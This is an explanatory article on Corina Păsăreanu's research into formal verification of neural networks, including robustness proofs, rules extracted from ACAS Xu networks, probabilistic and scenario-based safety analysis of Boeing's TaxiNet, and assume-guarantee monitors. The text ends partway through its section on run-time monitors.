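# Corina Păsăreanu on what formal verification can and cannot guarantee for AI

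## What can be proved about a neural network by itself, 2017 to 2021

Corina Păsăreanu is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and at NASA's Ames Research Center, where she works through the contractor KBR. She came to neural networks from analyzing ordinary software. Her background is in model checking, which automatically explores all the states of a model to check whether it can reach an error, and in symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers so that one run covers many inputs.

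Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tries. A proof needs a model, a specification (a precise statement of what the system or component must do) and a method that finishes in reasonable time on a model of realistic size.

For a neural network the model is the easy part. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, and anyone who has its weights can write that function down. The specification and the method are harder. Păsăreanu, in *SafeDNN*, a talk for NASA from about 2021 (the slides bear no date, but their latest citations are from that year), listed four difficulties:

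- Changes too small for a person to notice can make even a highly accurate network misclassify an input.
- Nobody understands well why a network gives a particular output.
- Networks learn from examples, without a high-level specification.
- Networks are very large and densely connected, and often have huge input spaces, which prevents thorough testing or verification.

She added a set of questions about the training data: whether there is enough of it, and whether it is biased or poisoned.

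The lack of a specification is most serious for perception networks, which turn sensor data such as camera images into an estimate of the state of the world. By contrast, the software's designers could write properties directly for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration. In one version, neural networks take in five numbers (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The condition translates into intervals on the five inputs, and the prohibition into a constraint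 on the output.

A network such as Boeing's TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images, takes pixels as input. Nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true exactly when the image shows a taxiway centre line. Cordeiro and colleagues note that most applications also lack a precise definition of the inputs the network will receive in operation. The common workaround is to write specifications for small regions around known examples.

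### Local robustness

Local robustness is the property that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of one chosen input. For a network F, a chosen input x and a distance ε, it reads:

for every x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x′) = F(x)

The formula needs no definition of a centre line, because the network's own answer at x serves as the reference.

The property has to be local. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), which Păsăreanu co-wrote, considered a global version, in which any two inputs closer than ε must share a label. This version fails at legitimate boundaries between classes, because the label has to change somewhere between the images of a 1 and the images of a 7, and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. Yet Gopinath and colleagues wrote that checks around a few single points provide "only very limited guarantees".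 They therefore used the data to find larger regions. They grouped labelled inputs by similarity and kept splitting any group that contained more than one label until each group had a single label. Then they tried to prove, one wrong label at a time, that the network never gave that label anywhere in the group's region. In the same region, the property could hold for some labels and fail for others. For a network that classifies traffic lights, a proof that it never mistakes green for red would be useful even if it sometimes mistakes green for yellow.

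A linear classifier with two classes shows what such a proof looks like. Suppose it gives an input (x₁, x₂) the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and assigns class A to positive scores and class B to the rest. The input (3, 1) scores 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. The boundary between the classes is the line where the score is zero, and the distance from (3, 1) to that line is its score divided by the length of the weight vector (3, 4), or 8/√(3² + 4²) = 8/5 = 1.6. This calculation proves that all of the infinitely many inputs closer to (3, 1) than 1.6 get label A. The safe distance depends on how distance is measured. If both coordinates may shift independently by up to the same amount, the label stays the same as long as that amount is less than 8/(3 + 4), or about 1.14.

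Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive ("on") and zero otherwise ("off"). As long as no neuron switches, the network is linear and the calculation above applies. The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, and these regions together make up the input space. The difficulty is the number of regions, since sixty neurons allow up to 2⁶⁰ patterns (about 10¹⁸), although many of those match no input.

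### Searching the regions around one input

*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) presented a method that searches only the regions near x. Păsăreanu was again a co-author, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021.

1. Start in the region that contains x. Compute from the network's gradients the flat boundaries at which the label changes and those at which a single neuron switches.
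2. If a label boundary lies within ε of x, find the point on it nearest to x (the projection) and run the network on that point. If the label differs, answer "not robust" and output the point as a counterexample. If the label is the same, the point has fallen outside the region in which the boundary is valid, and the answer is "unknown".
3. If no label boundary is that close, measure the distance from x to each boundary at which a neuron switches. Wherever the distance is below ε, add the region on the other side to a queue.
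4. Take the next region from the queue and repeat. When the queue is empty, answer "robust".

The method is fast because it measures the distance from x to the infinite plane containing a boundary, although the boundary is valid only along one side of its region. This takes one dot product, which graphics processors can compute in bulk. The plane can be nearer to x than the valid boundary but never farther, so the search may visit regions unnecessarily but never skips one within reach of x.

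The proof of correctness follows from this. If there were a counterexample within ε of x, the straight line from x to it would stay within ε and cross a chain of neighbouring regions, all of which the search would visit. In the last region, the search would find a label boundary and return "not robust" or "unknown", never "robust".

A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves the property in every case. Fast Geometric Projections is sound but not complete, because it sometimes returns "unknown". Its two main rivals for this measure of distance, GeoCert and MIP, are complete, but they have to solve a computationally demanding optimisation problem where Fast Geometric Projections computes a projection. Fromherz and colleagues gave each tool two minutes per image on 100 images of handwritten digits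 from the MNIST collection, with ε = 0.25.

| Hidden layers | Projections: median time | Robust / not robust / unknown / timeout | GeoCert: median time (timeouts) | MIP: median time (timeouts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 neurons | 0.012 s | 87 / 8 / 4 / 1 | 10.99 s (9) | 97.02 s (33) |
| 6 of 20 neurons | 0.174 s | 79 / 9 / 5 / 7 | 78.93 s (42) | over 120 s (100) |
| 9 of 20 neurons | 7.389 s | 44 / 16 / 3 / 37 | over 120 s (80) | over 120 s (100) |
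| 3 of 40 neurons | 6.712 s | 54 / 6 / 3 / 37 | over 120 s (73) | over 120 s (100) |

The paper reports a speedup of two to three orders of magnitude over GeoCert and at least four over MIP; the slides round the first figure up to three. Incompleteness was a minor problem, since only 0% to 7% of answers were "unknown" across the eight networks compared. Timeouts were a bigger problem. On a very small network, with nine layers of 20 neurons, 37% of images got no verdict within two minutes.

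### Rules recovered from a trained network

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse, Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to extract specifications richer than local robustness from the network itself. They looked for rules of the form Pre ⟹ Post, where Pre is an on/off pattern for some of the neurons and Post is a statement about the output, such as "the label is 1". The idea comes from program analysis, where each path through a program's if-statements has its own condition on the inputs. A ReLU neuron works like an if-statement, so an on/off pattern corresponds to a path.

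Their smallest example is a network with two inputs. Its first hidden layer has two neurons, one receiving x₁ − x₂ and the other x₁ + x₂. If the first neuron is on and the second is off, then x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the remaining weights always produce class 1. This rule covers a wedge of the plane, whereas a robustness proof would cover a disc around one point.

For larger networks, the researchers recorded which neurons in a layer were on or off for many inputs and trained a decision tree to predict the output from that record. Each branch of the tree gave a candidate rule. Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, then proved the candidate or produced a counterexample. On one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with six layers of 50 neurons, they found a pattern in the fifth layer for "clear of conflict" that matched 109,417 of their 384,221 inputs. After two rounds of tightening, Reluplex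 proved a version of it within five minutes. Under another rule, the network advises "clear of conflict" at one distance and pair of angles, whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. This rule surprised the domain experts, but they confirmed that it was valid.

The patterns also helped to prove properties that engineers had written beforehand. To prove that A implies B, one can pick a pattern σ in a middle layer, prove that A implies σ on the first part of the network, and prove separately that σ implies B. For one ACAS Xu property, this cut the proof time from 31 minutes to 7. A second property, over a much larger range of distances and speeds, ran for 12 hours in Reluplex without an answer. Păsăreanu's slides present its proof under the same rule, but in the paper the authors instead split the input region in two, because no single pattern covered all the inputs concerned. The proof for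 the part covered by known activation patterns took an hour. The rest ran as many parallel jobs, the longest of which took 2 hours 10 minutes.

Rules recovered from a network describe what it does, which may differ from what it should do. Gopinath and colleagues started with an image of a 1 that a network had labelled 2, and derived a region containing many more images with the same wrong label. A recovered rule becomes a specification only when someone who knows the task approves it. Aviation experts could do this for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A pattern over the neurons of an image classifier is much harder for an expert to judge. In her later work, Păsăreanu looks for specifications in the safety requirements of the whole system and in human concepts instead.

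### From yes or no to a probability

By 2020 Păsăreanu was also arguing against yes-or-no answers. In her slides she argues that properties of networks often do not hold, and that a check around one point then yields only a "no". Statistical testing scales better, but it gives no guarantees and tends to miss rare events. With Hayes Converse, Antonio Filieri and Divya Gopinath, she proposed computing probabilities from volumes. Their method runs the network on concrete inputs, collects the on/off patterns, discards repeats, and measures how much of the input space each pattern and its resulting label occupy. If all inputs are equally likely, the probability of an outcome is its volume divided by the total volume. In the small example above, with both inputs between −1 and 1, the wedge has area 1 in a square of area 4, so the rule applies with probability 25 per cent. The share of the space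 the analysis has covered serves as a measure of confidence.

On ACAS Xu, the method showed that "clear of conflict" decisions were highly robust, while the weak-left, strong-left and strong-right advisories were more vulnerable to small changes. Statistical sampling gave comparable figures but missed some cases with a nonzero probability of misclassification.

The slides include a proposal to use a histogram when inputs are not equally likely. This is feasible for five flight measurements but seems infeasible for all the images a camera might take. For perception, Păsăreanu later turned to a probabilistic abstraction, a table of error rates that replaces the camera and network.

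### What the tools handle in 2026

Most of the running times above are now out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen tools on the same hardware. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 checks, which originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Its 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all of them. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent.

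Larger networks are not always harder to verify. One benchmark has 60 local-robustness problems on six convolutional networks of about seven layers, trained to be provably robust, and includes problems that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. The best tool solved 38 of the 60. On two image networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it solved 160 of 200. Parameter counts are a poor guide because, as Fromherz and colleagues had already explained, the work depends on how many neurons can switch within the region under study, and training can push those switching points away from the data. Such training also lowers accuracy. The six networks in the hard benchmark classify between 41 and 85 per cent of test images correctly, and between 28 and 66 per cent both correctly and with provable robustness.

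A sound method can also have an unsound implementation. The organisers penalised eight of the thirteen tools for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. They penalised one tool 94 times and α,β-CROWN once. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce a proof with each positive verdict so that others can check the verdict.

### From a robust network to a safe system

The last item of future work in Păsăreanu's slides is to relate a network's properties to those of the autonomous system around it. She does not explain in the slides why this is difficult, but the reasons follow from the definition of local robustness and from the published numbers.

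The regions are small. In the digit experiments, ε was 0.25 for images of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Brightening every pixel by δ moves the image by √784 × δ = 28δ, so the proof covers a uniform change of at most 0.009, less than one per cent of the brightness range. Rain on a lens or a low sun changes an image far more than that, and in a pattern that a ball around the original image does not describe.

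A partial way around this is to replace the ball with the set of images that a second, generative network produces when it imitates a particular disturbance. A benchmark in the 2026 competition does this for slanted digits, following a 2022 paper that Păsăreanu co-wrote, and six tools solved all 72 of its problems. The guarantee then covers whatever the generative network can imitate. The proof does not establish whether real slanting or real rain looks like those images, which is an empirical question.

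A robust answer can also be wrong, because the formula for local robustness does not require the answer to be correct. One network in the Fast Geometric Projections experiments classified small colour photographs, and its designers had trained it heavily for ease of verification. The method proved the network's answer robust for 86 of 100 images, but only 27 of those answers were correct, so the other 59 were provably robust and wrong. This is an extreme case, since the smallest digit network had only 5 such answers.

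A network is only one part of a machine. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an "embedding gap" between the statements that verification tools prove, which are about vectors of numbers, and the requirements of the larger system, which concern aircraft, roads and people. Even if a network's answers were correct and robust on every test image, that would not show how the vehicle responds to an occasional wrong answer on another image. A steering controller may keep an aircraft on the taxiway after a single wrong position estimate but steer it off after several in a row. The outcome depends on the aircraft's speed, the controller's design and the taxiway's width, none of which appears in a property of the network alone.

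## The probability that a whole system fails, 2022 to 2025

TaxiNet is a 24-layer neural network that Boeing is developing for an experimental system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A camera on the aircraft takes a colour picture of 360 × 200 pixels, and TaxiNet uses it to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centre line, in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft and the line, in degrees). A controller steers according to these two estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. This repeating cycle of sensor, perception network, controller and vehicle is called a closed-loop system.

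Boeing named two safety limits. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, or it would leave the taxiway, and never turn more than 35 degrees away from the line, or it would be difficult to manoeuvre. Both limits concern the aircraft's position and heading, not the image, so engineers can write them as formulas.

The camera is the main obstacle to proving that the system satisfies them. The same position on the taxiway can produce many different images, depending on light, weather, skid marks and sensor faults. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to model the camera and its surroundings geometrically. One method took about an hour on artificial road scenes with up to 800 triangle edges, which are far simpler than a real airport.

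Other researchers train a second network to generate the images. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built a small generator whose inputs are the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities such as lighting. On an emergency-braking task with colour images, they either proved safety or found a failure for over 80 per cent of the possible starting states. This guarantee, too, applies to the real system only to the extent that the generator's images match the real camera's.

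### A table in place of the camera and the network

Păsăreanu's group chose not to model the camera at all. Its probabilistic abstraction gives, for each true state, the probability of each estimate. The group first used this idea in 2022 to design controllers. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, a case study for the verification conference CAV, then applied it to TaxiNet with a fixed controller:

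1. Divide the possible states into cells. There are five for position (centre, left, far left, right, far right) and three for heading (straight, left, right). The centre cell reaches 1.6 metres to either side of the line, and "straight" covers angles up to about 11.7 degrees. Anything beyond the safety limits is an error state.
2. Run the network on 11,108 labelled images and count how often it estimates each true cell as each possible cell. The result is a confusion matrix, which developers routinely compute anyway.
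3. Divide each count by the total of its row. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network got 4,748 right, so the probability of a correct estimate is 4748/7035 = 0.675.
4. Combine these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state.
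5. Compute the probability of reaching an error state within a given number of steps, using the model checker PRISM.

The confusion matrix for heading, with the resulting probabilities, is:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left (2,101) | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
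| Right (1,972) | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

The size of the table depends on the number of cells, not the size of the network, so the method would work equally well for a network with billions of parameters. It also needs no access to the network's weights. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of about 30 steps.

### Two control steps by hand

The model is small enough to check with a pocket calculator. The calculation below is not in the paper, but it uses the probabilities and rules from the model code in the paper's appendix.

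The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead. The network estimates its position as centre with probability 0.842, right with 0.148 and left with 0.010. The probabilities for heading are in the first row of the table, and the model treats the two estimates as independent. If the estimated position is "centre", the controller turns against the estimated heading. If the estimated position is off to one side, the controller turns back towards the centre, unless the aircraft already seems to point that way, in which case it goes straight. The probabilities of the three commands are therefore:

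- straight: 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.148 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.021 = 0.614
- left: 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × (0.675 + 0.021) = 0.121
- right: 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266

With perfect perception, the command would always be "straight" and the aircraft would never leave the centre, so all the risk in this example comes from the network.

A right turn puts the aircraft in the right-hand cell, pointing right. A second right turn would take it past the heading limit. The controller commands that second turn mainly when the network estimates "centre" and "left", a combination with probability 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.0363. Rarer combinations bring the total to 0.0368. The probability of two right turns in a row is therefore 0.266 × 0.0368, or about 0.0098. Two left turns are much less likely (about 0.000005), because the network recognises a left heading far more reliably. In total, the probability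 of a heading error within two steps is 0.98 per cent.

Leaving the taxiway takes at least three steps, such as a right turn followed by two steps straight on. The same method gives a probability of about 0.9 per cent that the aircraft leaves within three steps. Nobody can convert these figures into a risk per journey, because a step in the model has no set speed or duration.

The calculation also shows which of the network's mistakes matter. The network often mistakes a straight heading for a left one, but a single wrong turn is harmless if the next estimate is correct. The dangerous mistake is estimating "left" when the aircraft points right, which happened in 211 of 1,972 images. The overall accuracy figures (70 per cent for heading and 62 per cent for position) do not distinguish between these two mistakes.

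### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a run-time guard, a check that rejects estimates likely to be wrong. They derived its rules by property inference, this time looking for patterns of neuron values associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such pattern covered 755 of the 5,554 images used to derive the rules, and the network was wrong on all 755.

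On the separate set of 11,108 images, 82.1 per cent passed the guard. Among those, heading accuracy rose from 70 to 76 per cent and position accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts, for instance by handing control to the pilot. Repeating the two-step calculation with the new table gives a 0.43 per cent probability of a heading error, down from 0.98 per cent. The modest gain in accuracy more than halves the risk because the guard removes many of the dangerous mistakes. The network now mistakes a right heading for a left one in 4.8 per cent of cases, down from 10.7 per cent.

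The very low probability of an abort is less convincing. In the model, each new image fails with probability 0.179 regardless of the one before, so ten failures in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. Real images taken moments apart share the same glare or rain, so if one fails, the next probably will too. The chain also draws a new estimate at every step, so the same objection applies to the estimates. Mitra and colleagues list perception models that account for the sequence of images as future work.

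### How far the numbers can be trusted

The probabilities in the table come from a finite sample, so the researchers used a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the probability of an error, at confidence levels from 95 to 99 per cent. The computation scaled badly, and within a two-hour limit they could not get beyond N = 4, which in their code means three control steps.

To get even that far, they left out every error that did not occur in the data, and the main analysis also treats such errors as impossible. In the heading table, for example, the network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images. If the true rate were 0.14 per cent, about one test of this size in twenty would contain no such mistake. The mistake would often make the controller turn an aircraft that already points left further left, past the limit. Adding it to the hand calculation at a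 rate of 0.14 per cent raises the total only from 0.98 to 0.99 per cent, but makes the risk after an initial left turn about twenty times as high. The omission could matter much more for a more accurate network, whose remaining risk consists mostly of rare mistakes.

Păsăreanu and colleagues compared intervals with and without the unobserved errors in one case, over two control steps, and found very little difference. They also suggest that proofs about the network could rule out such errors, but nobody can define all the images an aircraft might capture when pointing left.

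In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) address rare errors. Mangal also co-wrote the 2023 case study. They warn that a single estimated probability can be "arbitrarily misleading" for rare pairs of state and state estimate, so they replace each probability with an interval. During operation, their method tracks where the vehicle might be and permits only actions that are likely enough to be safe for every table of probabilities within the intervals. They tested it on TaxiNet and three other tasks, but the version with a proven guarantee was too slow for the largest models.

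The division into cells introduces a different kind of error. The centre cell is 3.2 metres wide, and the network may well be more accurate in its middle than near its edge. The table averages over the positions in the test images, but an aircraft in operation may spend its time elsewhere in the cell. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing methods because some use confidence intervals to account for sampling error but ignore this mismatch, and others ignore both problems. Its method estimates from the data how perception changes within each cell and widens the intervals accordingly. In a simulated emergency-braking system, its safety estimates stayed cautious, whereas those of simpler methods did not.

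The most important assumption, stated by Păsăreanu and colleagues, is that the test images are representative and the distribution of images stays fixed over time. If the distribution changes (distribution shift), the measured error rates no longer apply. The confidence intervals do not help, because they only account for the limited number of images. A change of controller is less of a problem because, as Scarbro and Mangal explain, it alters how often the vehicle visits each state but not the error rate in a given state.

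In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a keynote at the Runtime Verification conference in October 2023, Păsăreanu answered several of these objections. She proposed local-robustness checks as run-time guards against adversarial inputs (images altered to deceive the network), and detectors to guard against images unlike the training data. For other rare events she recommended "smarter" sampling, such as stratified sampling, which deliberately collects enough examples from each category. If the data are not representative, she replied, the result is an average-case analysis, and the system should be safe at least in the average case. One could also leave the error rates as unknowns and derive suitable values from an analysis of the closed-loop system.

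The replies about guards are reasonable, but each guard needs its own evidence. A robust answer can still be wrong, and a detector can miss an unfamiliar image. The 2023 case study could not use standard checks at all, partly because TaxiNet outputs continuous numbers and the researchers had no access to its training data. Stratified sampling helps only with rare conditions that somebody has thought of. Her reply about the average case is correct in that a system that fails on average is not ready for use, but a system can pass on average and still be dangerous at night.

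### Separate tables for bright and dark

Later work on TaxiNet showed that average accuracy can hide large differences between lighting conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025), which Păsăreanu co-wrote, divided the images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91.25 per cent in bright images and 53.87 per cent in dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network estimated a left heading more often (621 times) than the correct one (499 times).

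The researchers therefore built a separate table for each lighting condition, this time for position and heading jointly. They defined a scenario as one lighting condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20. For each scenario, they computed a summary that gives, for each starting state, the probability of an error and the probability of ending in each safe state. Summaries can be chained to calculate the risk of two scenarios in a row. This is the risk of the first, plus the probability of ending the first in each safe state multiplied by the risk of the second from that state, added up over all safe states.

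The table below gives the highest error probability over two scenarios, or 40 steps. A "nominal" start means the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9. In the last column, it starts on the far right with a probability of at least 0.9.

| Lighting | Nominal start | Far-right start |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
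| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 | 0.399 |

The last row shows the result of using a single table for all images, which amounts to assuming that the lighting changes at random from step to step, in proportion to the bright and dark images in the data. From a nominal start, the pooled figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that stays in bright light and little more than half the true figure for one that stays in the dark. Even the best case, 3 per cent in 40 steps, is far too high for an aircraft in service. The comparison between conditions is more informative than any single number. Watson and colleagues say that such probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt", because their models are highly simplified.

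These figures require a known order of scenarios. For an unknown order, the researchers proved a rule that gives an upper bound. Suppose there is a condition on the aircraft's starting state, expressed in probabilities, with two properties. From any start that meets the condition, every scenario has an error probability of at most e. And if no error occurs, the aircraft meets the condition again at the end. It then survives each scenario with a probability of at least 1 − e, and all k scenarios with a probability of at least (1 − e)^k. The probability of an error is therefore at most

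1 − (1 − e)^k.

For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they proved this with e = 0.306. The bound is 0.52 for two scenarios, 0.84 for five and 0.97 for ten. The value for two is below the 0.551 in the table because some nominal starts do not meet the rule's condition. For bright scenarios alone, e can be 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.10 for ten scenarios and 0.63 for a hundred.

The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case in every scenario. It assigns a bright scenario a risk of 0.306, though the actual risk is usually far lower. It also assumes that every scenario begins from the worst start the condition permits, though a stretch of good light tends to bring the aircraft back to the centre. Unless e is zero, the bound approaches 1 as k grows, so it guarantees nothing over a long enough journey. The rule is most useful where a system never fails. A simulated racing car in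 the same paper had e = 0 on straight track, for any number of segments, but e rose to 0.74 with left and right turns in any order.

Dividing the data by condition weakens the original assumption without removing it. An expert still has to list the conditions, and somebody has to collect representative images for each. Rain and a dirty lens, for example, would each need their own data. Within a scenario, the error rates must depend only on the condition and the cell. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes between conditions to future work; dusk would be one example.

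### Measuring whether an old table still applies

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, criticize earlier probabilistic models of perception for offering no guarantee when images differ from those used to build the model. They propose a guarantee that weakens as the difference grows. Like Scarbro and Mangal, they begin with intervals around the error rates and compute β′, the lowest probability of a safe run that these intervals allow. They then record runs in the new environment and use Bayesian statistics to calculate γ′, the probability that its error rates also fall within the intervals. The guarantee is that, with probability γ′, the system has at least a β′ chance of completing a run safely in the new environment.

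If the new environment is very different, γ′ falls towards zero and the engineers know their proof no longer applies. In tests on an artificial path-following task and a simulated car on a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. It requires recordings from the new environment labelled with the vehicle's true position. Mitra and colleagues note that such data are plentiful in simulation but expensive to collect in the real world. Engineers run the check before deployment, so it cannot warn them if the weather changes while the aircraft is taxiing.

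## Assumptions that make a system safe, and monitors that enforce them, 2023 and 2024

A failure probability based on test images applies only as long as the images in operation resemble them. In the second half of her October 2023 keynote, Păsăreanu presented a worst-case analysis that needs no images. She returned to the subject in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, her June 2024 keynote at the NASA Formal Methods symposium. To guarantee safety without probabilities when nobody can verify the perception network, she leaves the network out of the proof, calculates what it would have to do for the system to be safe, and checks during operation that it does so.

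### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists developed assume-guarantee reasoning in the 1980s. They prove one part of a system safe on an assumption about the rest, then establish that assumption separately. For the taxiing aircraft, let M₁ be the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, M₂ the camera and the network, P the safety property and A an assumption about M₂. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule has two premises and a conclusion:

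1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: the controller and aircraft are safe if the assumption holds.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: the camera and network satisfy the assumption, whatever surrounds them.
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩: the two parts running together are safe.

The hard part is finding a suitable A. The first premise fails if A is too weak, and the second fails if it is too strong. In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002), Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer automated this step for ordinary software. Their algorithm computes the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on a component's surroundings that makes the component safe. In their small example, two programs share a variable and a lock. When analyzing one program, the algorithm finds that the other must hold the lock whenever it uses the variable. They also applied the algorithm to the control software of K9,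 an experimental Mars rover at NASA Ames. For one property, a model with 524 states yielded an assumption with 7 states, which the design of the surrounding software satisfied.

On the rover, the researchers could establish both premises for the design. They already expected that some environments would be impossible to model, and proposed using the assumption as a monitor in those cases. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh added in *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions* that violating the assumption could trigger recovery actions. Two decades later, Păsăreanu applied the same idea to a perception network.

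### Tracing errors back to an estimate

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapted the algorithm to TaxiNet. Their basic model has three cells for position (left, centre and right) and three for heading (left, straight and right), so the network has nine possible estimates. The centre cell extends 2.7 metres to either side of the line. The method works as follows:

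1. Assume perfect perception, so that every estimate matches the true state, and check the controller and dynamics with a model checker. Any error at this stage is a fault in the control logic. The TaxiNet model had none.
2. Drop that assumption and let the network return any of the nine estimates at any time.
3. Find every sequence of events that leads to an error. Trace it back through the steps that the network cannot influence, namely the controller's command and the aircraft's movement, until an estimate appears. A different estimate at that point would have prevented the error, so forbid this one there.
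4. Merge the results into a single machine that reads events in order and determines what may come next. If the same observed sequence could end either safely or in an error, treat it as an error.
5. Delete the forbidden transitions. The remaining machine is the weakest assumption.

Păsăreanu and her co-authors proved that a perception component satisfies this assumption exactly when the whole system containing it is safe, so the assumption is no stricter than safety requires. The theorem concerns an assumption about both true states and estimates. An assumption about estimates alone may have to be stricter, and sometimes no such assumption would make the system safe.

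### Wrong estimates that do no harm

In the model, an aircraft that is right of centre and heading right has to turn left, because another right turn would exceed the heading limit and going straight would take it off the taxiway. The controller turns left in response to three of the nine estimates: the correct one, "right of centre, heading right", and two that are wrong but equally safe, "right of centre, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". The network must therefore return one of these three whenever the aircraft is in this state.

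This is a specification for a perception network. It follows from the safety limits, the controller and the way the aircraft moves, so nobody had to describe a centre line in pixels to write it.

It also makes the difference between accuracy and safety measurable. The last two columns below follow from the error rates in the paper's appendix if errors in position and heading are again treated as independent.

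| True state | Safe commands | Safe estimates, out of 9 | Chance of a correct estimate | Chance of a safe estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | any | 9 | 65% | 100% |
| Right, straight | straight, left | 6 | 41% | 88% |
| Right, heading right | left | 3 | 31% | 74% |
| Left, heading left | right | 3 | 31% | 97% |

The network is equally accurate in the last two rows, but the probability of a dangerous estimate is 26 per cent on the right and only 3 per cent on the left. On the left, the network often mistakes the aircraft's position for the centre, but it recognises left headings so reliably that the controller usually turns right anyway.

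Testers can use such rules as a more relevant criterion than accuracy, by checking whether the network's estimate for a labelled image is in the permitted set. Developers could relax the training objective in the same way, which might produce a better network, but Păsăreanu and colleagues left that to future work. Their industry partner was already using the rules to help draw up requirements for the network. The researchers proved that a network that obeyed all the rules on every image would make the system safe, but a test can check only the images it includes. The rules are also specific to one controller, because an estimate counts as safe only if it leads that controller to issue a safe command.

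Stating the conditions is useful even without a proof that they hold. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees* (2025), a review of research on cyber-physical systems (physical machines controlled by software), found that safety analyses often leave their assumptions about perception unstated.

### How the method scales

The researchers divided the taxiway into more and more position cells and generated an estimates-only assumption each time on a MacBook Air:

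| Position cells | Possible estimates | States in the controller and aircraft model | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

As with the probabilistic abstraction, the network's size makes no difference. The assumptions are small enough to run as monitors. But roughly doubling the number of cells in the last step multiplied the time needed to generate them by 28, and a model that also included speed would have many more states. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest grouping estimates that lead the controller to the same decision.

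### A monitor in place of a proof

The second premise, that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, still has to be shown. In the paper, Păsăreanu and her co-authors call a formal check of this "infeasible", and on her slide she calls it "difficult (impossible?)". They give two reasons, the complexity of the network and the lack of a mathematical model of the camera and its surroundings. Verification tools now handle much larger networks, but that model is still missing.

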